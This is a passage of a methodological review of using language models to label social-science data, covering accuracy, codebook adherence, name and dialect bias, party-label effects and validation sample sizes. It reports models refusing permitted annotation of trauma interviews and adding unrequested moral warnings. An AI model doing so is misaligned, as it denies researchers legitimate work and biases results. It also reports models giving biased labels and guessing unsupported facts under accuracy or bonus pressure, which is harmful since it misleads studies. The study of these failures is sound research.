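*Sociological Methods & Research* published the study online in May 2025 and in print in August 2026. The journal version has the same main conclusion as the draft, and its keywords include Llama 3, the generation of Meta's models after Llama 2. The advice to train a bespoke model rather than label with a language model is slightly weaker, changing from "probably preferable" in the draft to "may be preferable" in the article.

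Newer models do much better on material that looks similar. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 configurations of 20 models on 150 transcripts in which a refugee describes unmet needs in a camp. Each model chose the speaker's main need from nine categories, such as food, education or physical safety. Thirty-two configurations agreed with the experts' labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80, and the best reached 0.92.

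This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the Rohingya study in several ways. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts in English from the researchers' outlines, so there was no translation, and the speakers' wording came from a language model. Most of the categories were standard in humanitarian work. The study also did not test whether the errors varied with the speaker's characteristics. The lead organisation, KoboToolbox, has built AI-assisted coding into its software, an interest that Marston and colleagues disclose.

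The remaining errors varied by category. Of the 14 models the team examined closely, 13 had particular trouble with physical safety, which speakers often express indirectly. None consistently used the "other" category well for needs that did not fit the list. Six often missed discrimination. If a speaker could not get medical treatment because of who they were, these models tended to record a need for medical treatment. A survey that used such labels would undercount discrimination, especially in the group that faced the most of it.

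Model settings also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of 0.65 when it answered directly and 0.84 when it reasoned at length first. A researcher who turned reasoning off to save money would have gotten much worse labels from the same model.

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used open models to propose themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived community firearm violence. Few of the proposed themes were relevant, and the models' safety restrictions led to "substantial narrative erasure". The models included versions of Llama with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the low relevance may not generalize to larger models. The erasure could still occur with a more capable model, which could also refuse to discuss violence.

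### Rituals in ethnographic writing

Researchers who compare cultures have to turn ethnographies, with their detailed descriptions of unfamiliar practices, into data. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 excerpts about rituals from 73 cultures. One expert had coded nearly all of the 115 features in the main dataset, such as the ritual's purpose, its duration and whether people danced.

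The average F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, so the use of small or old models cannot explain all of the poor results. Asking about several features together helped a little, as did taking the most common answer from ten runs for the open models.

The best models scored above 0.60 on features that ethnographers usually state outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral or involved singing, but below 0.30 on features that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort and emotional arousal. Models also scored lower on longer excerpts.

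The culture's region seemed to affect accuracy less than what the researcher asked about. After adjusting for other factors, Goodall and colleagues found that F1 scores were about 0.04 lower for texts from Oceania than for the reference region, and the shortfall for North America was not statistically significant. The sample had no matching set of texts about rituals that are common in online writing, so these results don't cleanly test whether models know less about small societies.

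A second dataset covered six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing or marching together, with labels from two human coders. The coders' agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (kappa, like alpha, measures agreement corrected for chance). Models generally did better on the behaviours where the coders agreed more. On synchronised singing, for example, the coders' kappa was 0.92 and the best model's F1 score was 0.75. Kappa and F1 are on different scales, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but the pattern across behaviours implies that some apparent model errors come from categories that are unclear to people too.

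People and models also made opposite mistakes. The human coders averaged a false positive rate of only 4 per cent but missed about half of the cases. Most models had higher false positive rates, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters marked almost every feature as present. Over-assignment thus appeared in ethnographic English as well as in translated interviews, so translation cannot be its only cause.

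### Does the model use the researcher's definition?

When a project gives an everyday word a special meaning, as the Rohingya study did with "aspiration", the labels will be wrong if the model uses the everyday meaning. This is a serious risk even for well-known concepts. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks and shows that one explicitly excludes labour strikes from protests, while another counts them as a type of protest. Student coders would ask whether strikes count, but a model will produce a plausible label even if the codebook doesn't say, so the researcher may never notice that the definition was incomplete. A more capable model cannot fix this, because the researcher has to decide what the concept includes.

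Even a complete definition helps only if the model follows it. Halterman and Keith (2024) tested this in *Codebook LLMs*, using small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) and real codebooks on American protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. The best F1 scores without training were 0.65 for the protests, 0.57 for the violence and 0.21 for the manifestos, whose codebook had 142 categories.

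In one test, researchers added a rule that a category did not apply if the text discussed an elephant, and then added a sentence about elephants to the text. A model passed only if it gave the right answer with and without the rule, and with and without the elephant sentence. The models did poorly. They also did worse when the researchers replaced informative category names with neutral ones like "LABEL_1", which suggests that the models had been relying on the names. One model labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from the welfare category.

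Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same three datasets and attached each definition to a different category name. A model that followed the definitions should have changed its labels to match. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the new definition 11 per cent of the time and kept to the label's original meaning 56 per cent of the time. On the manifestos, it followed the new definition 3 per cent of the time and the original meaning 30 per cent of the time, and most of its other answers matched neither.

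Swapping names is a rather unnatural test. A person who read that "riot" meant an assassination might suspect a misprint, and nobody would write a codebook that way. A more realistic test gives a model two definitions that researchers actually use for the same concept. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They tested six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, on three recent models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5. They also reworded some definitions without changing the rules, to see how many labels changed from wording alone.

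For every concept and model, switching to a competing definition changed 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as rewording did, so these models do use the definition in the prompt. They may still apply it incorrectly, since a label can change in the wrong direction. Rewording alone changed between 1.4 and 22 per cent of the labels, which is a lot of noise at the upper end. All six concepts are common in public debate, so a definition from a single research project might have less influence.

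Clearer codebooks help. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He and Brandt (2026) raised the average F1 score of four open models from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.633 with fuller guidance. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21 per cent of the labels in a subset of 312 texts, even though the definitions stayed the same. A researcher with an unusual concept can run the same kind of check without any human labels, by shuffling the entries or giving the category a neutral name and counting how many labels change.

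### Accuracy across languages

A researcher with interviews in another language can translate them into English or give the model the originals. The evidence reviewed in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) does not consistently support either choice. Rathje and colleagues found that GPT models were effective at analysing psychological content in 12 languages. Goodall and colleagues cite a study by Lupo and colleagues in which models did about as well as human annotators on difficult political texts, some of them not in English. The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so matching them was not a very high standard.

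Most of the data used to train models to follow instructions is in English, and most of the world's languages have few resources for training or testing models. Zaghouani describes work by Naous and Xu, who found that models handled names and other terms from Arab culture worse than those from Western culture, and that the gap was larger in Arabic than in English. A model that seems to handle a culture's terms well in English can therefore do worse on text that people from that culture write in their own language. Studies of Arabic hate speech have found that dialects add to the difficulty.

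These findings mean that translating the Rohingya interviews might have both helped and hurt, because it put the text in the models' strongest language but may have removed distinctions that mattered for the codes. Researchers can check this by having experts code a sample, running the model on both the original and translated text, and comparing the errors. Success in 12 languages is weak evidence that a model will work in another, particularly one with much less written text.

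### Training a small classifier instead

*A Method to Scale-Up Interpretative Qualitative Analysis* (Ashwin, Rao and colleagues, 2022) introduced iQual, a way to extend careful human coding to a larger sample. Sociologists first read interview transcripts, develop the codes and apply them to some of the interviews. A program then converts each question and answer into numbers, for example by counting words and short phrases and giving more weight to the distinctive ones. For each code, the researchers train a separate classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict the sociologists' decision from those numbers.

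They choose among classifiers by cross-validation. They divide the coded interviews into parts, train each classifier on all but one part, test it on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. The best-performing classifier then labels the uncoded interviews. A World Bank article about the method compares it to a dictionary made specifically for the interviews being analysed.

In the Rohingya study, the estimates from iQual's labels were similar to those from the sociologists' labels but had much smaller standard errors, because they used more interviews. The training interviews came from the same refugee and host groups as the interviews the classifier would later label, so it could learn how each group talked about its children. This makes differential error less likely, but the classifier could still do badly on one group if only a few of the coded interviews came from that group.

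The comparison with ChatGPT was also uneven. After setting aside 200 interviews for testing, the researchers had 589 for training, or roughly 7,400 coded exchanges, while ChatGPT had four examples per code. Language models can also gain from more coded examples. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the 20 coded examples most similar to each report of violence in Pakistan, its F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Most of the benefit evidently came from the human labels. On the two datasets with substantial gains, a simple program that gave each text the most common label among its nearest examples, without using a language model, achieved 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement.

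Training a language model on expert codes has a similar effect. In Halterman and Keith's tests, it raised Mistral-7B's F1 score on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82. But Mishra and colleagues found that such training made models more likely to keep a label's original meaning and did not reliably make them better at following a changed definition. A small classifier has the same limitation because it is never given the definition. If the sociologists moved the boundary between ambition and aspiration, they would have to recode their examples and retrain the classifier, while a user of a language model could start by editing the prompt.

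A current language model would probably beat iQual when there are few expert-coded examples. If a code applied to 1 per cent of exchanges, the Rohingya training data would contain only about 74 positive examples, and a smaller project might have five or ten. Word counts are also a poor guide to meanings that depend on context, such as when a parent hints at a fear without naming it. A classifier trained in one camp may fail in another where people use different words. For a familiar, clearly defined category, such as a need for food, a strong model may need no training examples at all.

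The classifier is more likely to outperform a language model when the researcher already has hundreds of coded interviews and the codes depend on conventions that are hard to write down. None of these studies ran a 2026 model on the Rohingya transcripts, so it is unknown whether iQual still has an advantage, or how large it is. A research team can compare the two methods on its own data by testing both on the same held-out interviews and regressing each method's errors on the speakers' characteristics. The team needs expert codes to check a language model anyway, and training a small classifier on them adds little work.

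## Labels that depend on who seems to be speaking

Regressing a model's errors on the speakers' characteristics can show that the two are related, but not why. In the Rohingya study, the refugees' and hosts' interviews differed in language, content and number of translations as well as in who was speaking. An experiment can separate these causes by having a model label two versions of the same text that differ only in a cue to the speaker's identity, such as a name.

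The label may change because a language model predicts its answer from everything in the prompt. If a party's name often appeared near hostile remarks about immigrants in the training data, the model is more likely to answer "negative" whenever the name is present, even if the statement is mild. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest this mechanism for political texts but concede that it is hard to confirm because little is known about how the models learned. A first name or a double negative could have the same effect.

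If the codebook defines the feature by what the text says, the feature is equally common in both versions because they say the same thing. Any gap between their labels beyond chance then doesn't reflect a real difference. If the codebook defines the feature by what the speaker is like, a name or a dialect might count as evidence, and it is harder to tell which label is wrong.

### Swapping the name

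*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports two such experiments on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, from nine organisations. The experiments produced more than 4 million yes-or-no judgements, nearly all from the one on names.

That experiment used 211 short self-introductions. In a typical one, the speaker gave their name and continued, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg inserted first names that Americans associate with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people, 40 for each group. The models judged whether each of 39 descriptions, such as "intelligent", "lazy" or "hireable", was more likely than not to be true of the speaker. The gap is the share of yes answers with a minority name minus the share with a white name of the same gender.

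Most of the notable gaps were between 1 and 8 percentage points, and many fitted stereotypes. Averaged over the models, an Asian name raised the share of people judged intelligent by 4.3 points and lowered the share judged confident by 3.6 points. A Hispanic name raised the share judged poor by 2.2 points. A Black name lowered the share judged self-disciplined by 6.0 points, and names from the other three groups also lowered it relative to white names. Some results contradicted stereotypes. For example, 18 of the 19 models judged people with Arab names to be less angry.

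The evidence for any single gap is fairly weak. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, group and description, 116 showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, by 1.2 points on average, but the gap was significant for only one. So much agreement on the direction would be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but eight of the models come from OpenAI, and all 19 were given the same introductions and names, so a peculiarity of the materials could have pushed them all the same way. Some names also suggest something other than the intended ethnicity. Bessie, Hattie and Mable, on the list for Black women, sound like older people, and the list for Arab men includes Rajesh, an Indian name.

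The models also had almost no evidence besides the name. Törnberg had removed any words relevant to the 39 descriptions, and the prompt required a yes or a no. A model that had to use someone's liking for routine to decide whether they were intelligent could only guess, and the name affected the guess. An actual interview or speech would usually contain better evidence, which should make the name matter less.

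Even so, gaps of this size can matter in large datasets. If the true rate of a feature were 20 per cent in both groups, a false gap of 1.2 points would usually be statistically significant with 20,000 texts per group.

Hireability went in the opposite direction from most of the other desirable traits. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by 7.6 points on average, and the gap was significant for 12 of them. All 19 also favoured Black names over white names, by 3.1 points on average, but the gap was not significant for any model. By contrast, employers in field experiments have called back fewer applicants with minority names.

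Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models not to discriminate in hiring, which outsiders can easily test for by swapping names, and that this training overcorrected. This is plausible, but the models showed almost no preference for Hispanic names (−0.1 points), and it is not obvious why the training would have left them out. Testing the same model before and after the training would show whether this explanation is right.

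### Writing the same thing in another dialect

More than 30 million people speak African American English, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The dialect has consistent grammatical rules that differ from those of standard American English. For instance, an unchanging "be" marks something that happens regularly.

Classifiers were biased against African American English before anyone used language models for annotation. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. All five classifiers tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes work by Sap and colleagues, also from 2019, in which classifiers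 were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive. The problem persists in tools that researchers still use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular toxicity classifier scored text in the dialect as 1.8 times more toxic on average.

These classifiers learned partly from human annotators' judgements, and the annotators may have misread the dialect. Davidson and colleagues also compared different tweets in each dialect, so the tweets' content could explain some of the difference.

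In the other experiment, Törnberg removed that difference by writing each text in both dialects. The texts were 15 self-introductions, with the same content as some in the name experiment, and 20 messages that expressed frustration or confronted someone. The African American English versions had documented features of the dialect, such as "ain't", double negatives and dropped forms of "to be". The models answered 14 questions about the introductions and judged whether the messages were toxic or angry.

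The gaps were much larger than those for names. The table gives the average change in the share of yes answers, in percentage points.

| Description | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |

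All 19 models rated the dialect versions as significantly less professional. Llama 4 Maverick labelled 94 per cent of the standard introductions as professional in tone, and none of the dialect ones. It also labelled 22 per cent of the dialect speakers, and none of the standard speakers, as probably having been in prison. For the messages, African American English raised the share labelled toxic by 9.1 percentage points and the share labelled angry by 15.3 percentage points.

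The gaps are larger partly because a name is a single word, while dialect can show in every sentence, and partly because a question about tone is directly about how a text is written. The comparison is fairer for hireability and self-discipline, and the dialect gaps are still larger there. The preference for Black applicants also disappears, which supports Törnberg's suspicion that developers corrected only the bias that is easiest to see.

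### How far to trust the dialect gaps

The size of a gap is a poor measure of error, because some of these labels have no agreed true value. If a codebook defined a professional tone as the formal style of an office, many human coders would also rate the dialect versions lower, and the model would arguably be following instructions. Törnberg replies that nothing in the grammar of African American English makes it less professional, and that the gap reflects the dialect's low prestige, but both points can be true. A researcher studying how employers would perceive a text may want the labels to reflect that prejudice, but one studying how politely people address their colleagues would want to keep it out.

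The 9.1-point gap in toxicity is better evidence of error than the 77.4-point gap in professional tone, because most definitions of toxic language concern insults, threats and contempt, which are the same in both versions of a message. The toxicity gap could easily affect a study. If half of one group's messages were in African American English and none of another group's were, the first group would appear about 4.5 points more toxic without having said anything worse.

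The toxicity result rests on only 20 messages, however, and a gap of 9.1 points amounts to fewer than two of them changing label. Running 19 models on the same messages 50 times makes the estimate for those messages more precise, but provides no information about other messages. The texts are also artificial, and a real speaker might use fewer or different dialect features in a self-introduction. The choice of features probably matters, since *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were among the strongest triggers of a preference for standard English in six open models. That study measured which continuation of a text the models preferred, which is a different task from labelling.

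Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, also found a dialect gap with real tweets, so the gap is not just an artefact of Törnberg's texts. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, which crowd workers had rewritten in standard English, and had three models rate each version from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models tended to rate the African American English versions lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones.

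Kondapally and colleagues found that the gap grew when a model saw both dialect versions of a text side by side. Törnberg's models read texts in batches of ten, with each text equally likely to be in either dialect, so only about one batch in 500 would have contained a single dialect. Mixing dialects within a batch may have enlarged the gaps. A researcher who puts many tweets in one prompt, as Pipal and colleagues did to cut costs, creates the same conditions. Labelling each text separately would probably reduce the problem but not remove it, because the ratings of single tweets also differed by dialect.

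Törnberg had no human raters, so the experiment cannot show whether models are worse than the student coders they replace. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The cues in both of Törnberg's experiments are specific to the United States, so the results do not show how a model would treat a Bangladeshi surname or a regional accent in a German transcript.

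It is unclear whether models treat a dialect differently when someone names it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues found that models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs without being told the speakers' race. Training with human feedback widened the difference between these hidden stereotypes and the views models expressed openly about African Americans. Developers may have suppressed only the visible form of the bias. But when Kondapally and colleagues told their models which dialect each tweet was in, the gap between the dialects grew, whereas it should have shrunk if training had taught the models to be careful whenever race was explicit.

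### Party labels on political statements

The effect of party labels on language models can be compared directly with their effect on people. In an experiment that Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer published in 2018, ten coders read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and decided whether each was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Some statements had no party label. The others had a randomly chosen one, so "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin "We Greens" or "We Social Democrats".

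Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled every statement ten times with each party's name attached and ten times with no party named. The table shows results from an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how far each party's name moves a coder's rating along the scale from negative to positive.

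| Party named in the statement | Effect on human coders | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.20. People reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the models also reacted clearly to the Social Democrats. The effect of the People's Party on the models was small, and it was not significant in regressions that did not adjust for the content of each statement.

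On this scale, the Green label affected the models' ratings about twice as strongly as people's, and the Freedom Party label more than three times as strongly. How much a label changes the actual ratings depends on the statement. For a statement of typical content, the Green label raised the probability of a "positive" rating by about 22 percentage points among people and 46 points among models. The regression coefficients imply that, without a party label, the models would have rated such a statement neutral about 77 per cent of the time, which left plenty of room for a label to change the rating. Many other statements were clear enough that no label could change their rating. Across all statements, the Green label raised the models' share of positive ratings by 13.9 points, and the Freedom Party label lowered it by 15.9.

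Those averages better indicate what would happen in a dataset. If the Greens and the Freedom Party had issued the same 200 statements, the models would have labeled a share of them positive that was about 30 points higher for the Greens. A researcher comparing the parties' manifestos would get a gap of this size from the labeling alone.

The usual checks could miss this bias. The Llama models gave almost identical answers in all ten runs, but that consistency did not show that the answers were valid. Pooling the statements would have hidden how much GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders varied by party. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's.

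Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that using the party name is sometimes reasonable. "Modern and objective" could well mean fewer immigrants if the Freedom Party wrote it and better integration if the Greens did, and a reader who knows Austrian politics would take this into account. This argument holds when the researcher wants each party's real position and the model's information about the parties is accurate and current. It fails when the study is meant to find out whether the parties differ, because the labels then reflect what the model already associated with each party. The statements dated from 1986 to 2013, and parties change their positions, so a model could attribute a party's recent views to an old manifesto. The researcher can avoid these problems by deleting party names before annotation, though a distinctive slogan may still identify the party.

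### Facts that come from memory

A text about a famous person can lead a model to supply facts that the text does not contain. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with the names of 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed over the previous year. They wrote short texts about ordinary individuals with these names. For comparison, they used matched names, including invented ones and ones that shared only a first name or surname with the celebrity.

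Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the person's occupation, age, country and gender. The instructions told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine".

When a text contradicted the facts about the celebrity whose name it used, for example by describing a famous actor's namesake as a plumber, no model ever gave the celebrity's details. But when the text left these details out, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0 per cent of the time, age group 14.9 per cent and country 6.8 per cent. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when the text said only that she liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. It never filled in these details for invented names. Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for these three attributes when the text left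 them out.

Checking the labels against an encyclopedia would not have revealed the problem, because 98.6 per cent of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity. Those labels were still wrong for the study, because the variable was meant to record what the text said. A human coder who recognised the name might make the same mistake and so agree with the model.

These errors depend on fame, so they are differential in any comparison of well-known and obscure people. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the occupation 30.7 per cent of the time for people who had attracted steady attention, but 7.3 per cent of the time for those known from a single burst of publicity. Politicians were among the groups most affected, at 23.6 per cent. A political scientist who used such a model to find which legislators mention their own professional background could easily overestimate how often the famous ones do.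 Such errors are unlikely in interviews with anonymous refugees.

The wording of the instructions also affected the labels. Wang and Song added a sentence saying that experts would check the labels and that the project would remove inaccurate annotators. This raised the rate of remembered occupations from 17.0 to 25.7 per cent. Offering a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine" raised it to 29.3 per cent. A researcher who adds a warning about accuracy to encourage careful work might therefore get less valid labels.

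Replacing every name with a placeholder eliminated the remembered facts, and so did reminding the models that the person might only share a celebrity's name. But the reminder also made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender even when the text stated it, and its accuracy on gender fell from 86 to 78 per cent. Names also led all three models to guess gender for people who were not famous. When the text gave no indication of gender, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "cannot determine" only 68 per cent of the time, although the instructions required that answer every time.

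The texts in Wang and Song's study were short and formulaic, and only one of the three models drew on remembered facts when labelling them. The results still help interpret Törnberg's experiment with names, in which the texts also did not mention what the model had to judge. Törnberg's models had to answer, whereas two of Wang and Song's three models reliably declined to guess an occupation, age or country when given the option. A "cannot tell" option might remove many of the name gaps, although nobody has tested this on the same introductions, and the guesses about gender suggest that some would remain.

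### Answers that sound acceptable

Survey respondents often give answers that seem respectable, which is called social-desirability bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for a similar bias in three open models with 7 billion parameters: Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, attitude to abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte compared their labels with the human labels supplied with the tweets.

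All three models understated opposition to abortion. Humans had labelled 67.5 per cent of the 280 tweets as against abortion, but Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9 per cent that way, and Zephyr 27.9 per cent. The models labelled many of the other opposing tweets as having no clear stance. A researcher using Zephyr would have concluded that most of the tweets did not oppose abortion.

Error of this kind also shrinks differences between groups. Zephyr detected at most 41 per cent of the opponents (27.9 / 67.5 = 0.41), and fewer if it produced any false positives. If its error rates were the same for religious and secular authors, a real difference of 30 points between them would appear as at most 12 points.

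The models erred in opposite directions on harmful language. Zephyr missed 73 per cent of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the others. Mistral wrongly labelled 60 per cent of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, so it estimated that 75 per cent of the tweets were hateful, compared with 43 per cent in the human labels. Zephyr's estimate for hate speech matched the human figure only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the rest.

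Kotte interprets both patterns as social-desirability bias. A model might underuse a harsh label because it is unpleasant to apply, or overuse it to avoid seeming tolerant of hate. But this explanation fits almost any result. Weak models make many mistakes on difficult tweets, and some of those mistakes will skew toward or away from the harsh label for ordinary reasons, such as how explicit an insult must be before the model counts it.

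A more direct test is whether the errors grow when the prompt emphasises good behaviour. Kotte tried a prompt describing the model as a responsible assistant committed to safety and fairness. Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion fell from 43.9 to 37.1 per cent, a change of 19 of the 280 tweets. Zephyr's estimate fell slightly, but Qwen's rose slightly. Asking the models to reason before answering raised Mistral's estimate to 53.9 per cent but made Qwen's worse.

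The errors are large and well documented, but their cause remains uncertain. Kotte notes that larger or commercial models may behave differently, and the finding on abortion covers one topic on one platform. Comparing one model before and after its safety training, on sensitive and neutral topics of equal difficulty, would better test the explanation.

### Texts that a model refuses to label

A model may also produce no label. Developers train models to decline some requests, and many services add separate filters that block certain prompts or replies. Whether a text goes unlabeled can depend on who wrote it as well as on its subject.

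In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, the study of Black men who had survived firearm violence, small Llama models refused on average 44 per cent of the requests in each experiment, most often because of graphic descriptions of violence. Sexual activity and race, both central to the original research, also led to many refusals. Slang and explicit language in African American English, especially one racial slur that the men used without hostility, almost guaranteed a refusal. For some of the men, the models ignored up to 65 per cent of what they had said.

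An example with invented numbers shows how uneven refusals can bias a comparison. Two groups each describe violence in 30 per cent of their interview passages. The model refuses to label 5 per cent of the other passages in both groups. It refuses 60 per cent of the violent passages from the first group, whose dialect triggers more refusals, and 20 per cent of those from the second. Violence then appears in 15 per cent of the first group's remaining passages and 27 per cent of the second's. The researcher would find a large difference between two groups that described violence equally often, even if every label the model produced was correct.

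Refusals can also depend on which group a text is about. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language. Refusal rates, which include replies that added unnecessary moral advice, ranged from 3 to 32 per cent across models and datasets. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among refusals as among all posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. Rewriting hate speech may trigger more refusals than labelling it, so these rates cannot be applied directly to annotation. But a similar pattern in a labelling project would make hatred based on nationality look rarer than it is.

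Newer models may refuse much less. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested how models handled material on social issues, and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 1.2 per cent. Even a low overall rate can harm a study if the refusals cluster on its topic. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4 per cent of the material, most often on topics politically sensitive in China, such as the one-child policy, so a study of Chinese politics could lose far more than 2.4 per cent of its texts.

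*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes refusals that the model writes itself from error messages and stock replies, which probably come from a moderation filter. The model's own refusals can vary from one run to the next, so asking again may produce a label. A filter will probably block the same text every time, and a script may record the resulting error as a blank.

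Blanks can also have harmless causes, and the cause is not always easy to identify. In Törnberg's name experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable answers to only 70 per cent of the requests. Törnberg attributes this to safety filtering on questions about negative traits in one passage, and to trouble with the required answer format in another. Only the formatting failures might be unrelated to the content. Törnberg found no sign that models refused one dialect more often than the other, which makes it less likely that missing answers created the dialect gaps.

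Automatic counts of refusals are also unreliable. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators read 500 replies that a small model had classified as refusals and found that 27 per cent contained a real answer surrounded by warnings. Deleting all 500 would have discarded usable labels, probably on the most sensitive texts.

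## Designing a human check that can detect bias

Labelling errors vary so much between models, topics and kinds of text that researchers cannot look up how biased the labels in a new project will be. They have to check the model's labels against human labels for a sample of the project's own texts. Many published checks of this kind use too few texts to show whether the model errs more often on one group than on another.

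### Why each task needs its own check

In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) used GPT-4 to repeat 27 annotation tasks from 11 recent social science articles. The datasets were password-protected or came directly from the original researchers, so the human labels were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data.

GPT-4 typically did well across the 27 tasks, with a median accuracy of 0.85 and a median F1 score of 0.71, but its F1 scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. On nine tasks, it missed more than half of the true cases, produced more false positives than true positives, or both. Its F1 scores on two tasks that used the same collection of political speeches were 0.81 and 0.26, so testing a model on one category may not show how well it will label another, even in the same texts.

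*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) reports on the same 27 tasks, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Rewriting the prompts to address the model's mistakes usually helped only a little. GPT-4 did poorly on tasks that needed cultural knowledge, such as telling national, racial and religious identities apart. It beat a small classifier trained on 250 human-labelled examples on 18 of the 27 tasks, but did worse than the classifier on 10 of the 14 tasks with enough data to train it on 1,000.

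Performance still varies by task in models newer than GPT-4. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test takes items labelled by at least three people, replaces one person's label with the model's and measures how much agreement changes. By default, a model passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10 per cent. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with each model's best prompting method. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

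About 100 items are often enough for this test, so ruling out an unsuitable model takes little effort. However, the test measures agreement over the whole sample, and comparing groups of speakers requires more data.

### Why one accuracy figure fails

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even 95 per cent accuracy offers little protection against bias if the errors are related to the variables in the study. If one group wrote 5 per cent of the texts, a model could mislabel all of them and still be 95 per cent accurate.

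A small sample makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of texts in each group have the feature, and the false positive rate is 5 per cent in group A and 12 per cent in group B. A researcher who checks 50 texts per group will find about 40 in each that lack the feature. The model will have wrongly labelled about two of these in group A and five in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About one time in six, group B will show no more false positives than group A. The difference will be statistically significant at best about one time in five.

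Checks this small appear in leading journals. Desai and colleagues cite one that used 50 of 68,000 posts. If 45 of 50 labels were right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's accuracy would run from about 78 to 97 per cent. A category that applied to 2 per cent of the posts would be absent from more than a third of such samples.

Some researchers label a fixed share of their data instead. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, cites simulations in which labelling about 1 per cent was enough to validate a classifier, provided that human coders agreed well. With roughly 98,000 posts, this gave a fairly large sample of 1,000. But the precision of a check depends on how many texts are labelled, and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. In the two-group example, with 5,000 texts per group, 1 per cent would be only 50 texts from each.

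### Drawing the sample

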